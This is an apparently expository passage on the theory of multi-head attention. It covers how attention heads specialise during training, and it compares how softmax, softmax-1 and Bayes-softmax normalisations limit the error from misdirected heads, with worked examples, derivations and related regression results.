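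### Syntactic heads in BERT-Small

Catteau and colleagues looked for a similar threshold in a language model. They trained BERT-Small, which has 4 layers of 8 heads, to fill in masked words. They used 21 training-set sizes, ranging from 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens from books and Wikipedia. The five runs at each size differed in initial weights, batch order and dropout. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, and they evaluated the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

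The test for syntactic heads used 1,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* with annotated grammar. The annotations give nearly every word a parent. For example, a subject's parent is its verb. For each head, the test measured how often the word with the most attention was the parent, using both attention from the child word and attention to it. The score is the share of correct parents for the best head.

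This score rose sharply over a limited range of training-set sizes, as the training and validation losses changed abruptly. The five runs also differed most from one another near the rise. Earlier work had found a similar jump over training time, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that suppressing syntactic attention delays the capability that normally follows it.

In a further experiment, Catteau and colleagues trained models on 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences for 15,000 steps. The abrupt drop in loss that accompanies syntactic attention appeared only with enough data. This mostly answers the possible objection that models with little data overfit early, so their best checkpoint comes early, perhaps before syntactic heads have had time to form. The learning rate also affected the critical size, so that size doesn't depend on the data alone.

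The experiment supports a threshold in the amount of data better than it supports the rest of the theory. The score depends only on the best head and would be just as high if all 32 heads had learned the same thing, so it doesn't show that the heads differ. There was also no sign of a cascade. When the researchers scored the four most common grammatical relations separately, all four emerged at about the same training-set size. That would fit the theory if the four had similar strengths, but nobody has measured those independently. Catteau and colleagues point out that a model of finite size can't show a true phase transition.

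### Watching heads diverge during training

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) tracks all 16 heads of a small language model during training. The model has two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward layers.

They measured how much information it takes to specify a head's weights. Hold the rest of the model fixed, and let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights whose loss is within $t$ of the current loss. The coefficient is

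$$\lambda_h = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

If halving the tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of $2^{10}$, the coefficient is 10. A head with a low coefficient has many equally good weight settings. The researchers estimate the coefficient by randomly perturbing the head's weights and recording how much the loss rises.

The curves for the 16 heads start out similar and then diverge. Grouping them by shape alone recovers the types that the researchers had assigned by studying the heads' behaviour:

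- Two *previous-token* heads attend to the token just before the current one.
- One *current-token* head attends to the current token itself.
- Two *induction* heads continue repeated text: if "A B" has appeared before and A appears again, they help predict B.
- Eleven *multigram* heads help predict common phrases and matching pairs such as brackets.

In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, tend to have lower coefficients than heads that memorise many phrases.

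This is consistent with interchangeable heads separating in stages. The two induction heads are harder to reconcile with the single-location theory, in which heads separate together along the same feature. One formed several thousand training steps before the other. By the end of training, their coefficients were almost equal on general text, but the later head's was clearly higher on computer code. Removing that head hurt predictions most where the repeated text contained punctuation and special characters. Two heads that look like duplicates on general text can therefore specialise differently.

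Heads also changed roles after they had separated. At step 8,500, the previous-token and induction heads were still helping to predict simple phrases. One first-layer head handled one set of phrases at that point, but by step 50,000 it mainly handled brackets and was passing information to a bracket-matching head in the second layer. A single-layer theory can't represent this kind of change.

The estimation method assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true during training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the values. They used separate evidence to classify the heads at the end of training, removing each head and examining the tokens whose predictions worsened most.

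Averaging over heads can completely hide specialisation. In the Open-Sora runs, average temporal attention showed no robust transition, even though a few heads became much more concentrated.

### When heads stay alike

When the flipping part is set to zero, so that the signal never varies, Catteau and colleagues find no specialisation at any amount of data. A single key vector works for every sequence, so the heads are duplicates but do no harm. A strong constant feature also makes heads less specialised, though the effect is milder. In the two-head layers trained by Sagitova and colleagues, the key vectors pointed in more similar directions when the constant feature was stronger, and in less similar directions when the flipping feature was stronger.

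In sequences of two tokens, the growth rate $c$ is zero. If a signal and its opposite are equally likely, specialising couldn't help anyway, because the error floor for softmax heads is then 0.5, the same as the error of the plain average of the two tokens.

Heads may also need more time to specialise than training allows. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the number of heads, so at the same learning rate, a layer with 16 heads takes about eight times as long to leave the saddle as a layer with two. The rate also falls as sequences get longer. With two heads and a feature of strength 2, it is 0.19 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 100. Both effects arise because the gradients are small near the saddle. Developers commonly train language models with optimisers that rescale small gradients, so the delay may be much shorter in practice.

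A layer can also have too few heads. In the solutions that Catteau and colleagues study for Gaussian signals, each feature needs a pair of heads with opposite signs, so a layer of $H$ heads recovers at most $H/2$ features. The overlaps with any weaker features beyond these stay at zero, regardless of the amount of data.

Extra heads still specialise. With eight softmax heads and two Gaussian features, there are only four combinations of signs, and the heads divide evenly along each feature. The surplus heads become near-copies of specialised heads and are misdirected on the same sequences as those heads.

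## How three normalisations treat a misdirected head

An averaging layer can reduce the effect of a misdirected head only if the normalisation lets that head's share of the output shrink. Standard softmax gives every head a total weight of 1 on every sequence, so its error cannot fall below a certain level when a signal and its opposite can both occur. Sagitova and colleagues compare it with two alternatives. Softmax-1 lets each head's total weight fall towards 0. Bayes-softmax keeps the layer's total weight at 1 but gives most of it to the heads with high scores.

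### The three formulas

Let $s_{h\ell}$ be the score of token $\ell$ in head $h$. Standard softmax divides each exponential $e^{s_{h\ell}}$ by the sum over the head's own tokens, $\sum_{j} e^{s_{hj}}$. Softmax-1 adds one more term to that sum:

$$a_{h\ell} = \frac{e^{s_{h\ell}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{j} e^{s_{hj}}}$$

Here $b_h$ is a learned bias for each head. Miller's original version has 1 in place of $e^{b_h}$. On their poster, Sagitova and colleagues describe the extra term as a zero token added to the sequence. A vector of zeros has a score of 0 with any key vector, and $e^0 = 1$, which is the extra term in Miller's version. With the bias, each head can learn its own score for the zero token. Because the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1, the output tends to be too small, so the layer multiplies the average over heads by a learned number $v$, which is the same for every head and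 every sequence.

Bayes-softmax uses one denominator for the whole layer:

$$a_{h\ell} = \frac{e^{s_{h\ell} + b_h}}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{g=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{s_{gj} + b_g}}$$

The double sum runs over all head-token pairs. A single head's weights can sum to anything between 0 and $H$, but these sums always average 1 across the heads. With one head, the formula reduces to standard softmax.

### Two opposite heads

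This example uses two heads with opposite key vectors and a sequence of five tokens. The relevant token scores 6 in the first head and −6 in the second, and the other four tokens score 0 in both. For softmax-1, both biases are 3 and the output scale is 2. For Bayes-softmax, the two biases are equal, so they cancel. The values in the table were calculated from the formulas, not taken from the paper.

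| | Softmax | Softmax-1 | Bayes-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight contributed by the first head | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Weight contributed by the second head | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Combined weight on the relevant token | 0.495 | 0.944 | 0.981 |
| Combined weight on each irrelevant token | 0.126 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Lost signal | 0.255 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Injected noise | 0.064 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
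| Error | 0.32 | 0.011 | 0.0005 |

Under standard softmax, the second head returns almost exactly the average of the four irrelevant tokens, which makes up half of the output. Softmax-1 adds $e^3 \approx 20.1$ to each head's denominator. The first head's exponentials sum to 407.4, so its output barely changes. The second head's exponentials sum to only 4.0, so its total weight drops to 0.17. Bayes-softmax pools the two sums, which leaves the second head with about 1% of the total weight (4.0 out of 411.4).

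The output scale accounts for little of the improvement. Doubling the output of standard softmax in this example would lower its error only from 0.32 to 0.25.

In practice, irrelevant tokens would not all score 0. With the more realistic scores from the earlier calculation (1.95, 0.56, −0.56 and −1.95), the errors rise to 0.41 for softmax, 0.066 for softmax-1 and 0.003 for Bayes-softmax. Most of the softmax-1 error comes from one irrelevant token that scores 1.95 in the misdirected head, not far below the bias of 3.

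### A threshold between noise and signal

The bias works as a threshold. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026)) proves that softmax-1 weights are ordinary softmax weights multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$\text{gate}_h = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b_h - \mathrm{lse}_h}}, \qquad \mathrm{lse}_h = \log \sum_{j} e^{s_{hj}}$$

The quantity $\mathrm{lse}_h$ is close to the highest score when one token scores much higher than the rest. The gate is 0.5 when $\mathrm{lse}_h$ equals the bias, about 0.95 when it is 3 above the bias, and about 0.05 when it is 3 below. In the example, $\mathrm{lse}_h$ is 6.01 for the first head and 1.39 for the second, so the gates are 0.95 and 0.17. With the gate, lowering all of a head's scores together lowers its total weight, which is impossible with standard softmax.

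If the signal is strong enough, the threshold can be far above the noise and far below the signal. Sagitova and colleagues use this to prove that softmax-1 can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, even if a signal and its opposite both occur. They assume that every signal is longer than some bound $B$ and let $B$ grow. Their construction has two opposite heads with key vectors of length about $B$, biases of $B^{3/2}$ and an output scale of 2.

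For $B = 100$, the relevant token typically scores about 10,000 in the aligned head, well above the threshold of 1,000. Noise tokens score about ±100. In the opposite head, the relevant token scores about −10,000 and the noise stays below the threshold, so that head outputs almost nothing. Only the aligned head is active, and the output scale of 2 makes up for the inactive one.

This arrangement fails when the signal is nearly perpendicular to both key vectors, because neither head reaches the threshold and the output is close to zero. With two features, signals of length 100 and all directions equally likely, this happens on about 6% of sequences. The share shrinks as $B$ grows, so the theorem holds, but a length of 100 means a squared length of 10,000, while the experiments mostly use signal strengths of 20 or less. The proof also shows only that suitable settings exist, not that training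 finds them.

The right threshold also depends on sequence length. If the number of irrelevant tokens scoring 0 rises from four to 999, the misdirected head's $\mathrm{lse}_h$ is 6.9 and its gate opens to 0.98 at the same bias. The solvable model has a fixed sequence length, so training can fit the bias to that one length.

### The cost of a fixed output scale

Softmax-1 adjusts each head to the sequence but keeps the output scale $v$ fixed, which causes errors when the number of active heads varies. Suppose $n$ heads put all their weight on the relevant token and the rest are silent. The output is $vn/H$ times the relevant token, and the error is $(1 - vn/H)^2$. If one head is active on half of the sequences and two are active on the other half, the average error is lowest at $v/H = 0.6$. The output is then 0.6 times the target with one active head and 1.2 times with two, for an average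 error of 0.10, even though no head attends to a wrong token. Bayes-softmax avoids this error because dividing by the pooled sum brings the total weight back to 1 however many heads are active.

The scale also enlarges the noise that gets past the thresholds. Suppose eight heads are each tuned to a different feature, and each sequence contains one of those features. The matching head gives the relevant token a score of 6, and all other scores are 0. Since only one head in eight is active, it needs a scale of about 8 to restore its output to full size. The small leaks from the other seven heads add up instead of averaging out. With biases of 3, each of those heads leaks a weight of 0.04 to every token. The error is 0.37, and the best scale for these biases, about 5.4, only reduces it to 0.17. Bayes-softmax has an error of 0.007 on the same scores.

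Raising the bias would reduce the leaks, but it would also make the output depend more on the exact score of the relevant token. The next table shows the two opposite heads again, with different values of that score.

| Score of the relevant token | Softmax | Softmax-1, bias 3, scale 2 | Softmax-1, bias 6, scale 4 | Bayes-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and −5 | 0.33 | 0.028 | 0.22 | 0.003 |
| 6 and −6 | 0.32 | 0.011 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
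| 7 and −7 | 0.31 | 0.008 | 0.21 | 0.0001 |

With a bias of 6, softmax-1 does even better than Bayes-softmax when the score is 6. But the aligned head then produces only half its full output, and a scale of 4 is right only for that score. At a score of 7 the output is nearly one and a half times the right size, and at 5 it is only about half the right size. Scores in real sequences vary by more than this because the relevant token also contains noise.

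### Deriving Bayes-softmax

Bayes-softmax is derived from the probability that each token is the relevant one. Suppose the hidden directions are known and there are finitely many possible signals. Signal $\theta$ occurs with probability $P(\theta)$ and adds the vector $\hat{k}(\theta)$ to the relevant token.

A token's noise has variance 1 in every component. The probability density of $X_\ell$ if it contains the signal, divided by its density if it is pure noise, is therefore

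$$\frac{e^{-\lVert X_\ell - \hat{k}(\theta)\rVert^2/2}}{e^{-\lVert X_\ell\rVert^2/2}} = e^{\,\hat{k}(\theta)\cdot X_\ell \,-\, \lVert\hat{k}(\theta)\rVert^2/2}$$

In high dimensions the hidden directions are nearly at right angles to one another and have a length close to 1, so $\lVert\hat{k}(\theta)\rVert^2$ is close to $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Every position is equally likely in advance. Weighting the ratio by $P(\theta)$, adding up over the possible signals and applying Bayes' rule gives

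$$P(\epsilon = \ell \mid X) = \frac{\sum_\theta P(\theta)\, e^{\,\hat{k}(\theta)\cdot X_\ell - \lVert\theta\rVert^2/2}}{\sum_{j}\sum_\theta P(\theta)\, e^{\,\hat{k}(\theta)\cdot X_j - \lVert\theta\rVert^2/2}}$$

The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the tokens under these probabilities. This is exactly what a Bayes-softmax layer computes if each possible signal has its own head, with

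$$k_h = \hat{k}(\theta^h), \qquad b_h = \log P(\theta^h) - \frac{\lVert\theta^h\rVert^2}{2}$$

The logarithm in the bias favours common signals, and the other term, $-\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2$, corrects for strength. A long key vector gives some noise tokens high scores by chance, so $e^{\hat{k}(\theta)\cdot X_\ell}$ averages $e^{\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2}$ for a noise token. Subtracting $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2$ from the score makes this average 1.

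Sagitova and colleagues print the bias in this result as the product $-\lVert\theta^h\rVert^2 \log P(\theta^h)/2$. This appears to be a misprint, because the sum above follows from their own formula for the best estimator. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) also supports the sum, showing that softmax gives Bayesian probabilities when each score is the log prior plus the log likelihood, up to a shared constant.

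The difference matters if some signals are rarer than others. For two signals of squared length 10 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the sum gives biases of about −5.1 and −7.3, which favours the common signal by a factor of 9, as it should. The product gives about 0.5 and 11.5, which favours the rare signal by a factor of 59,049. If all signals are equally common and equally strong, each formula gives every signal the same bias, which cancels.

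### How many heads the task needs

The derivation gives one head per possible signal. Duranthon and colleagues proved that a single standard softmax head is already optimal when there is only one possible signal. A feature whose sign flips needs two heads, however likely each sign is. In the earlier example with a common and a rare sign, standard softmax used ten heads to match the nine-to-one ratio. Bayes-softmax puts that ratio into the biases, so two heads are enough.

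One head cannot replace two here. According to *Attention Implements the Fisher Geometry of Exponential Families*, a single attention head can represent exactly the log-linear posteriors. The posterior for a signal and its equally likely opposite depends on $e^{s} + e^{-s}$, which is large when the score $s$ is far from zero in either direction, and no linear score has this shape.

A Gaussian signal can take infinitely many values, so one head per signal is out of the question. The sum over signals becomes an integral, which a layer can only approximate. For isotropic Gaussian signals of strength $\nu$ the integral has a closed form, and the ideal score of token $\ell$ is

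$$\frac{\nu}{2(1+\nu)}\,\sum_{f=1}^{F} \left(k^*_f \cdot X_\ell\right)^2$$

At $\nu = 10$, this is about 0.45 times the squared length of the token's component along the hidden directions. A few heads can approximate this quadratic score because a pair of opposite heads already responds to large values of either sign.

Bayes-softmax has a drawback that does not appear in the single-location task, where every sequence contains a relevant token. The layer's total weight is always 1, so the layer cannot signal that no token is relevant. If all scores are 0 and the correct output is zero, Bayes-softmax returns the plain average of the five tokens, with an error of 0.20. In the same case, softmax-1 with two heads, biases of 3 and a scale of 2 has an error of 0.03.

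The derivation can be extended to cover the case it omits, in which no token is relevant. If this case has probability $\pi_0$, the pooled sum of exponentials in the denominator gains the term $L\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)$. The result, which is not in the paper, combines an extra denominator term, as in softmax-1, with competition between heads.

### Errors after training

Sagitova and colleagues trained layers with each normalisation and compared the final errors. They used five-token sequences and five runs per setting. They calculated the errors from their equations for the overlaps instead of training on full-length token vectors, so the results apply to unlimited fresh data.

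The first comparison varied the number of heads, with four features and a signal strength of 10. With the flipping spike, where each sequence contains one of the four features, the error of Bayes-softmax fell until there were four heads, at which point it matched the lowest error any method could achieve. Training had therefore found suitable key vectors and biases without access to the hidden directions.

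With Gaussian signals, the error kept falling as the number of heads grew, but five heads were enough to come close to the optimum. This is surprisingly few for signals that can point anywhere in four dimensions. One possible reason is that five is the smallest number of key vectors that can give every signal direction a positive overlap with at least one of them. Five vectors do this when they point to the corners of a regular simplex, the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron.

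The second comparison used two features and four heads and varied the signal strength. With the flipping spike, standard softmax and softmax-1 performed almost equally well at every strength, because all the heads can stay aligned with the signal and switching some off gains little. With isotropic Gaussian signals, the error of standard softmax levelled off as the signal grew stronger, while the error of softmax-1 kept falling. Bayes-softmax performed best and stayed very close to the optimum.

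Maps of the attention weights fit this explanation. Sagitova and colleagues plotted the weights on five sequences for layers with four heads and three Gaussian features. Softmax-1 gave misdirected heads less weight than standard softmax did, and Bayes-softmax gave them less still.

The normalisation also affects how soon heads separate. For Bayes-softmax, the coefficients in the paper give a simpler growth rate near the saddle than for standard softmax:

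$$\frac{2(L-1)}{L^2}\cdot\frac{\nu}{H}$$

Bayes-softmax heads separate 67% faster than standard softmax heads for sequences of five tokens, but only 2% faster for 100 tokens. They still separate for sequences of two tokens, where standard softmax heads do not in this approximation.

### Handwritten digits

The digit-detection task is a less artificial comparison. Sagitova and colleagues took 10,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, scaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1, and subtracted the average image. They multiplied one image by 0.3 and added it to one of five patches of random noise. The ten-head layer had to return the patch with the digit. Softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax had lower errors than standard softmax.

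The derivation prescribes 10,000 heads for the exact posterior, because each image is a different signal. Bayes-softmax has only ten heads here, so it can only approximate that posterior. Its heads learned clear digit patterns, which suggests that they use something like a template for each digit.

Subtracting the average image probably made the task harder for standard softmax. Raw pixel values are never negative, so the raw images all lie in one half of the space, and a head can align with what they have in common. After the subtraction, the images average to zero, so any direction that overlaps positively with some of them must overlap negatively with others. Standard softmax cannot reach zero error under that condition. With raw images, the gap might have been as small as it was for the flipping spike.

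### What pruning does to each layer

Sagitova and colleagues tested pruning with eight heads, four features and a signal strength of 10. Under each of the three normalisations, they could remove about $H - F = 4$ heads before the error rose much, leaving about one head per feature.

Beyond that point, softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax deteriorated more than standard softmax, and their errors varied more between the five runs. Sagitova and colleagues conclude that the remaining heads are strongly specialised and that these layers rely on all of them together.

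The layers that degrade most also started with the lowest error, so their error had the most room to rise. In the example with two opposite heads, deleting one head and rescaling raises the error of standard softmax from 0.32 to 0.62, averaged over the two signs of the signal. Deleting a head from the Bayes-softmax layer raises its error from 0.0005 to the same 0.62, because a single Bayes-softmax head is a softmax head. Standard softmax looks more robust here only because its error was already high before the deletion.

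### Bayes-softmax in a real layer

The extra arithmetic in a full-size Transformer would be slight. Let $Z_h = \sum_\ell e^{s_{h\ell}}$ be the sum that head $h$ computes anyway and $r_h$ its ordinary softmax output. With Bayes-softmax, the layer's output becomes

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} g_h\, W_O^h\, r_h, \qquad g_h = \frac{H\, e^{b_h} Z_h}{\sum_{g} e^{b_g} Z_g}$$

Each head runs as usual, and the layer then rescales the head's output by one number. For a head with 128 components attending to 1,000 tokens, the usual computation takes about 256,000 multiplications per query, and the rescaling adds 128. If the heads are on different processors, the processors must also exchange their sums, a few numbers per token.

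Adapting an existing model to Bayes-softmax would be harder. Under standard softmax, adding a constant to all of a head's scores changes nothing, so nothing in training makes scores comparable between heads. Under Bayes-softmax, adding 5 to all of one head's scores multiplies its influence relative to the others by about 148. Switching a trained model would therefore give some heads great influence arbitrarily, and the model would need at least some further training.

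Competition between heads may also be undesirable. In the single-location task, all the heads have the same target token, so it makes sense for the head with the highest scores to suppress the rest. In a language model, one head may attend to the previous word while another attends to the subject of a verb, and later layers may need both. Bayes-softmax would weaken whichever head had the lower scores, even if it attended to the right token.

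There appears to be no published test of Bayes-softmax in a language model. The closest design is in *Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys* (2021), which gives every token several keys within each head. The head adds up the exponentials for a token's keys and normalises over all keys of all tokens. The resulting weights have the same form as the combined weights of Bayes-softmax, but each head is normalised separately, and a token's keys all share one value vector. The solvable model also has shared values, since every head returns the tokens themselves, so a Bayes-softmax layer there is equivalent to a single head with several keys per token.

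The table shows average accuracy on three tasks from Long Range Arena, a set of tests with long input sequences. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Heads | One key per token (%) | Several keys per token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.73 | 61.05 |
| 2 | 60.25 | 61.36 |
| 4 | 61.23 | 61.63 |
| 8 | 61.49 | not reported |

The benefit is largest for a single head and comes mostly from the retrieval task, where accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.6%. In language modelling on Wikipedia text, models with four such heads matched or outperformed ordinary models with eight. These results show that several keys can replace some heads, but the experiments did not test whether heads with different value matrices should compete.

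Other designs do weight whole heads according to the input, but they compute the weights separately from the attention scores. *A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads* (2020) treats ordinary multi-head attention as a uniform average over groups of heads and learns input-dependent weights for the groups. In the large language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), each head has an independent gate between 0 and 1, so one gate can close without another opening.

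Xu and colleagues use a softmax across heads, which is closer to Bayes-softmax, and tested it in language models with 340 million parameters. One set of gates determines which heads a token writes to, and another determines which heads it reads from. The gates add only two small matrices per layer. The models improved at language modelling and retrieval, but they use linear attention, which drops the softmax over tokens to save computation. The gains may come from restoring some of the selectivity that linear attention lacks, so they don't show that a standard Transformer would benefit from a softmax across heads.

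## What output weights and layer normalisation can and cannot remove

The error floor for standard softmax applies to a layer that gives every head the same factor $1/H$. A real Transformer learns value and output matrices, which can shrink a head that is useless on every input. This is the main objection to applying the result to real models. But the learned matrices are the same for every input, so when a head is useful on some inputs and misdirected on others, they can only balance keeping its useful output against reducing its noise.

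### One fixed weight per head

Sagitova and colleagues represent learned output weights with softmax-v, which keeps standard softmax but replaces $1/H$ with a learned number $v_h$ for each head:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} v_h \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_{h\ell}\,X_\ell$$

Take sequences of five tokens and one hidden direction with a varying sign. Head 1 matches one sign and head 2 matches the other. Suppose the signal is so strong that the matching head puts all its weight on the relevant token while the misdirected head spreads its weight evenly over the other four. If head 2 is useful on a share $p$ of the sequences, the average error is

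$$(1-p)\left[(1-v_1)^2 + \frac{v_2^2}{4}\right] + p\left[(1-v_2)^2 + \frac{v_1^2}{4}\right]$$

The table gives the weights that minimise this error.

| Share of sequences where head 2 is useful | Best $v_1$ | Best $v_2$ | Error | Error without head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.094 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If head 2 is never useful, its best weight is zero and the noise disappears. If it is useful on one sequence in ten, its best weight is 0.31. That weight lowers the error on the tenth sequence from 1.24 to 0.72 but raises the error on the other nine from 0.001 to 0.024.

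The argument behind the floor for uniform weights extends to any set of non-negative fixed weights (the paper does not include this derivation). Let $V = \sum_h v_h$, and let a signal and its opposite be equally likely. Each head's mean weight on the relevant token is at most $(L+1)/(2L)$, so the layer's mean weight $\bar a$ on that token is at most $V(L+1)/(2L)$. The layer's total weight is $V$ on every sequence, and whatever misses the relevant token does least damage when it spreads evenly over the rest. Hence

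$$\mathcal{E} \;\ge\; (1-\bar a)^2 + \frac{(V-\bar a)^2}{L-1} \;\ge\; \frac{L-1}{L(L+3)}$$

The second step uses the best total weight, $V = 2(L+1)/(L+3)$. For five tokens, the lower bound is 0.10, and the same argument gives 0.20 for uniform weights. The sharper limit of 1/2 on each head's mean weight raises these bounds to 0.20 and 0.31. For $L$ tokens and non-negative weights, this limit gives a lower bound of $1/L$, which the two heads in the table reach when both signs are equally common.

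This floor falls as sequences get longer, whereas the floor for uniform weights never drops below 0.25. With 100 tokens, a misdirected head that spreads its attention evenly returns a small vector, the average of 99 noise vectors. The layer can then roughly double its output to restore the signal, which can reduce the error to 0.01. But the signal must be strong enough for the relevant token to outscore 99 others, while the misdirected head still weights those others about equally. If a misdirected head instead puts all its attention on one irrelevant token, the best weights for the two heads give an error of 0.5 at any length.

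### Subtracting the noise

Output matrices can also make a head's contribution negative. Sagitova and colleagues claim a positive lower bound for every choice of fixed weights, including negative ones, but their printed proof does not seem to establish this. The proof compares each head's attention weight on the relevant token under a signal and under its opposite. When the signal reverses, this attention weight falls for some heads and rises for others, so the changes can cancel in the sum. The proof replaces each head's alignment with its absolute value, which gives all the changes the same sign. The bound for non-negative weights does not depend on this step.

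In a small example of this cancellation, two opposite heads give the relevant token scores of 6 and −6, with all other scores at 0. A third head has a key vector of zero, so it always returns the plain average of the five tokens. With output weights of 4/3 on each opposite head and −5/3 on the third head, the layer puts a weight of 0.988 on the relevant token and 0.003 on each of the others, for an error of 0.0002. Reversing the signal only swaps the roles of the opposite heads, so the error stays the same.

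A fixed subtraction can remove the noise because the noise is predictable. Whichever sign occurs, one head returns the relevant token and the other returns the average of the irrelevant ones, so that average can be subtracted without identifying the misdirected head.

The noise stops being predictable when the misdirected head favours one irrelevant token. With the more realistic scores used earlier for a signal strength of 10, that head gives about 74% of its weight to a single token. The three heads then have an error of 0.58, which is worse than the 0.41 from averaging the two opposite heads. A signal of length 60, which corresponds to a signal strength of 3,600, would allow a key vector of length 0.1. This would produce very little noise in the scores, and the error would be about 0.003.

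Exact cancellation is therefore possible in principle, but only with signals far stronger than those in the paper's experiments. In those experiments, Sagitova and colleagues report that softmax-v, like standard softmax, falls behind softmax-1 on strong isotropic Gaussian signals but not on the flipping spike.

### When a value matrix can tell tokens apart

A value matrix can remove noise as well as change a head's scale. Suppose relevant tokens use only the first half of the vector components and irrelevant tokens use only the second half. A matrix that keeps the first half and deletes the second makes a misdirected head return zero. The average of two opposite softmax heads would then contain about half of the relevant token and no noise, and doubling it would bring the error close to zero.

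In the single-location task, any matrix that deletes the noise also deletes part of the target, because relevant and irrelevant tokens both fill all $D$ dimensions and the model has to return the relevant token with its noise. Sagitova and colleagues acknowledge that in more realistic settings the two kinds of token may occupy different subspaces, which value matrices, output projections or feed-forward layers could separate. A language model may therefore need normalisation less than the theory suggests. How much less depends on how often irrelevant tokens carry information in the same directions as relevant ones.

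### Surplus heads in linear regression

Surplus heads do no lasting harm in another solvable problem, *in-context linear regression*. Each prompt contains examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$ and a new input $x_q$. The outputs follow $y_n = w \cdot x_n$, with a new vector $w$ for every prompt. The model must infer the relation from the examples and predict $y_q$.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, study heads without softmax. In the simplest version, each head $i$ has one key vector $k_i$, one query vector $q_i$ and one number $v_i$ as its value weight. The prediction is

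$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,(\beta \cdot k_i)(q_i \cdot x_q), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n$$

With many examples, the prediction is exact if $\sum_i v_i k_i q_i^\top$ equals the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. This condition constrains only the sum. If a direction needs a total coefficient of 2.5, the prediction is the same on every prompt whether one head supplies all of it or two duplicate heads supply 1.25 each.

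When the weights start small, the heads learn the principal directions of the inputs one at a time, beginning with the direction of largest variance. In an experiment with four directions of variance 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss fell in four steps of roughly those sizes. Heads that have not yet learned a direction keep value, key and query weights close to zero, so if the layer has more heads than it needs, the extra heads contribute almost nothing on any prompt. Zhang and colleagues derive this pattern with an approximation that closely matches their simulations. When they added softmax, the loss still fell in several separate steps.

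Whether surplus heads stay near zero may depend on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses the same linear heads under an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of updates across the directions of a weight matrix. It finds that all heads are learned at the same time. Surplus heads might therefore not stay near zero under Muon, but they could still be harmless because the prediction depends only on the sum of the heads.

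A linear attention head also outputs exactly zero when the query $x_q$ has no component along $q_i$, because its weights don't have to sum to 1. Comparing the regression model with the single-location task is therefore more informative when the regression model keeps softmax.

*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) provides such a comparison. Each prompt contains several regression tasks. Each task has its own block of input directions and its own component of the output, and each head has a separate output weight for every task.

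If there are at least as many heads as tasks, one head provably takes over each task. This is the head with the largest output weight for that task at the start of training. By the end, the ratio of the other heads' output weights for the task to this head's is exponentially small in the square root of the embedding dimension. The proof assumes unlimited training data, specially structured initial weights and a clear initial lead for one head on each task.

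Their approximate equations imply that the error would be higher if these output weights did not vanish. For a task with ten input dimensions, 100 examples and no noise in the labels, the task's own head reaches an error of about 0.21, as a share of the target's variance. If a head that specialises in another task had the same output weight for this one, the error would rise to about 0.51, because that head would weigh the examples by similarity in an unrelated block of directions. A softmax head can therefore do harm in regression too, but training avoids this by setting the unwanted output weights to almost zero.

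### Surplus heads that help by cancelling

In the proof by Chen and colleagues, every output weight starts positive and stays positive, so the heads never subtract from one another. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) finds that when training starts from random weights instead, the heads' output weights sum to roughly zero. With two heads, training produces opposite patterns of weights.

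Expanding softmax for small scores shows why this is useful. If head 1 gives example $n$ the score $s_n$ and head 2 gives it $-s_n$, their attention weights are approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\,(1 + s_n - \bar s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\,(1 - s_n + \bar s)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score. Adding the two outputs would leave only the plain average of the labels, which carries no information about the new input. Subtracting one from the other removes that average and leaves $\frac{2}{N}(s_n - \bar s)$. If the scores are proportional to $x_n \cdot x_q$, the result is one step of gradient descent on the examples, with their mean removed. He and colleagues call this a debiased gradient descent predictor. They show that it outperforms a single head and comes within a constant factor of the best possible error.

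In the example with ten dimensions and 100 examples, the equations of Chen and colleagues imply that an opposite pair with small scores would lower the error from 0.21 to about 0.09. The additional head then helps because its fixed negative weight cancels an unwanted term that appears on every prompt. The third head in the single-location example works the same way, but here the cancellation does not need an exceptionally strong signal.

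### Why the two settings disagree

Uniform aggregation explains part of the disagreement. Without learned output weights, the single-location layer can't remove even a head that is useless on every sequence. Adding these weights lets it remove such a head, but the floor for non-negative weights remains. The assumption about whether a head's usefulness changes from input to input matters more.

In the regression problem of Chen and colleagues, every prompt contains every task. A head that specialises in task 1 is therefore useful for the first output component but not the second on every prompt, and fixed output weights can represent this exactly. In the single-location task, all heads write to the same output, and a head that matches one sign is right on some sequences and wrong on others.

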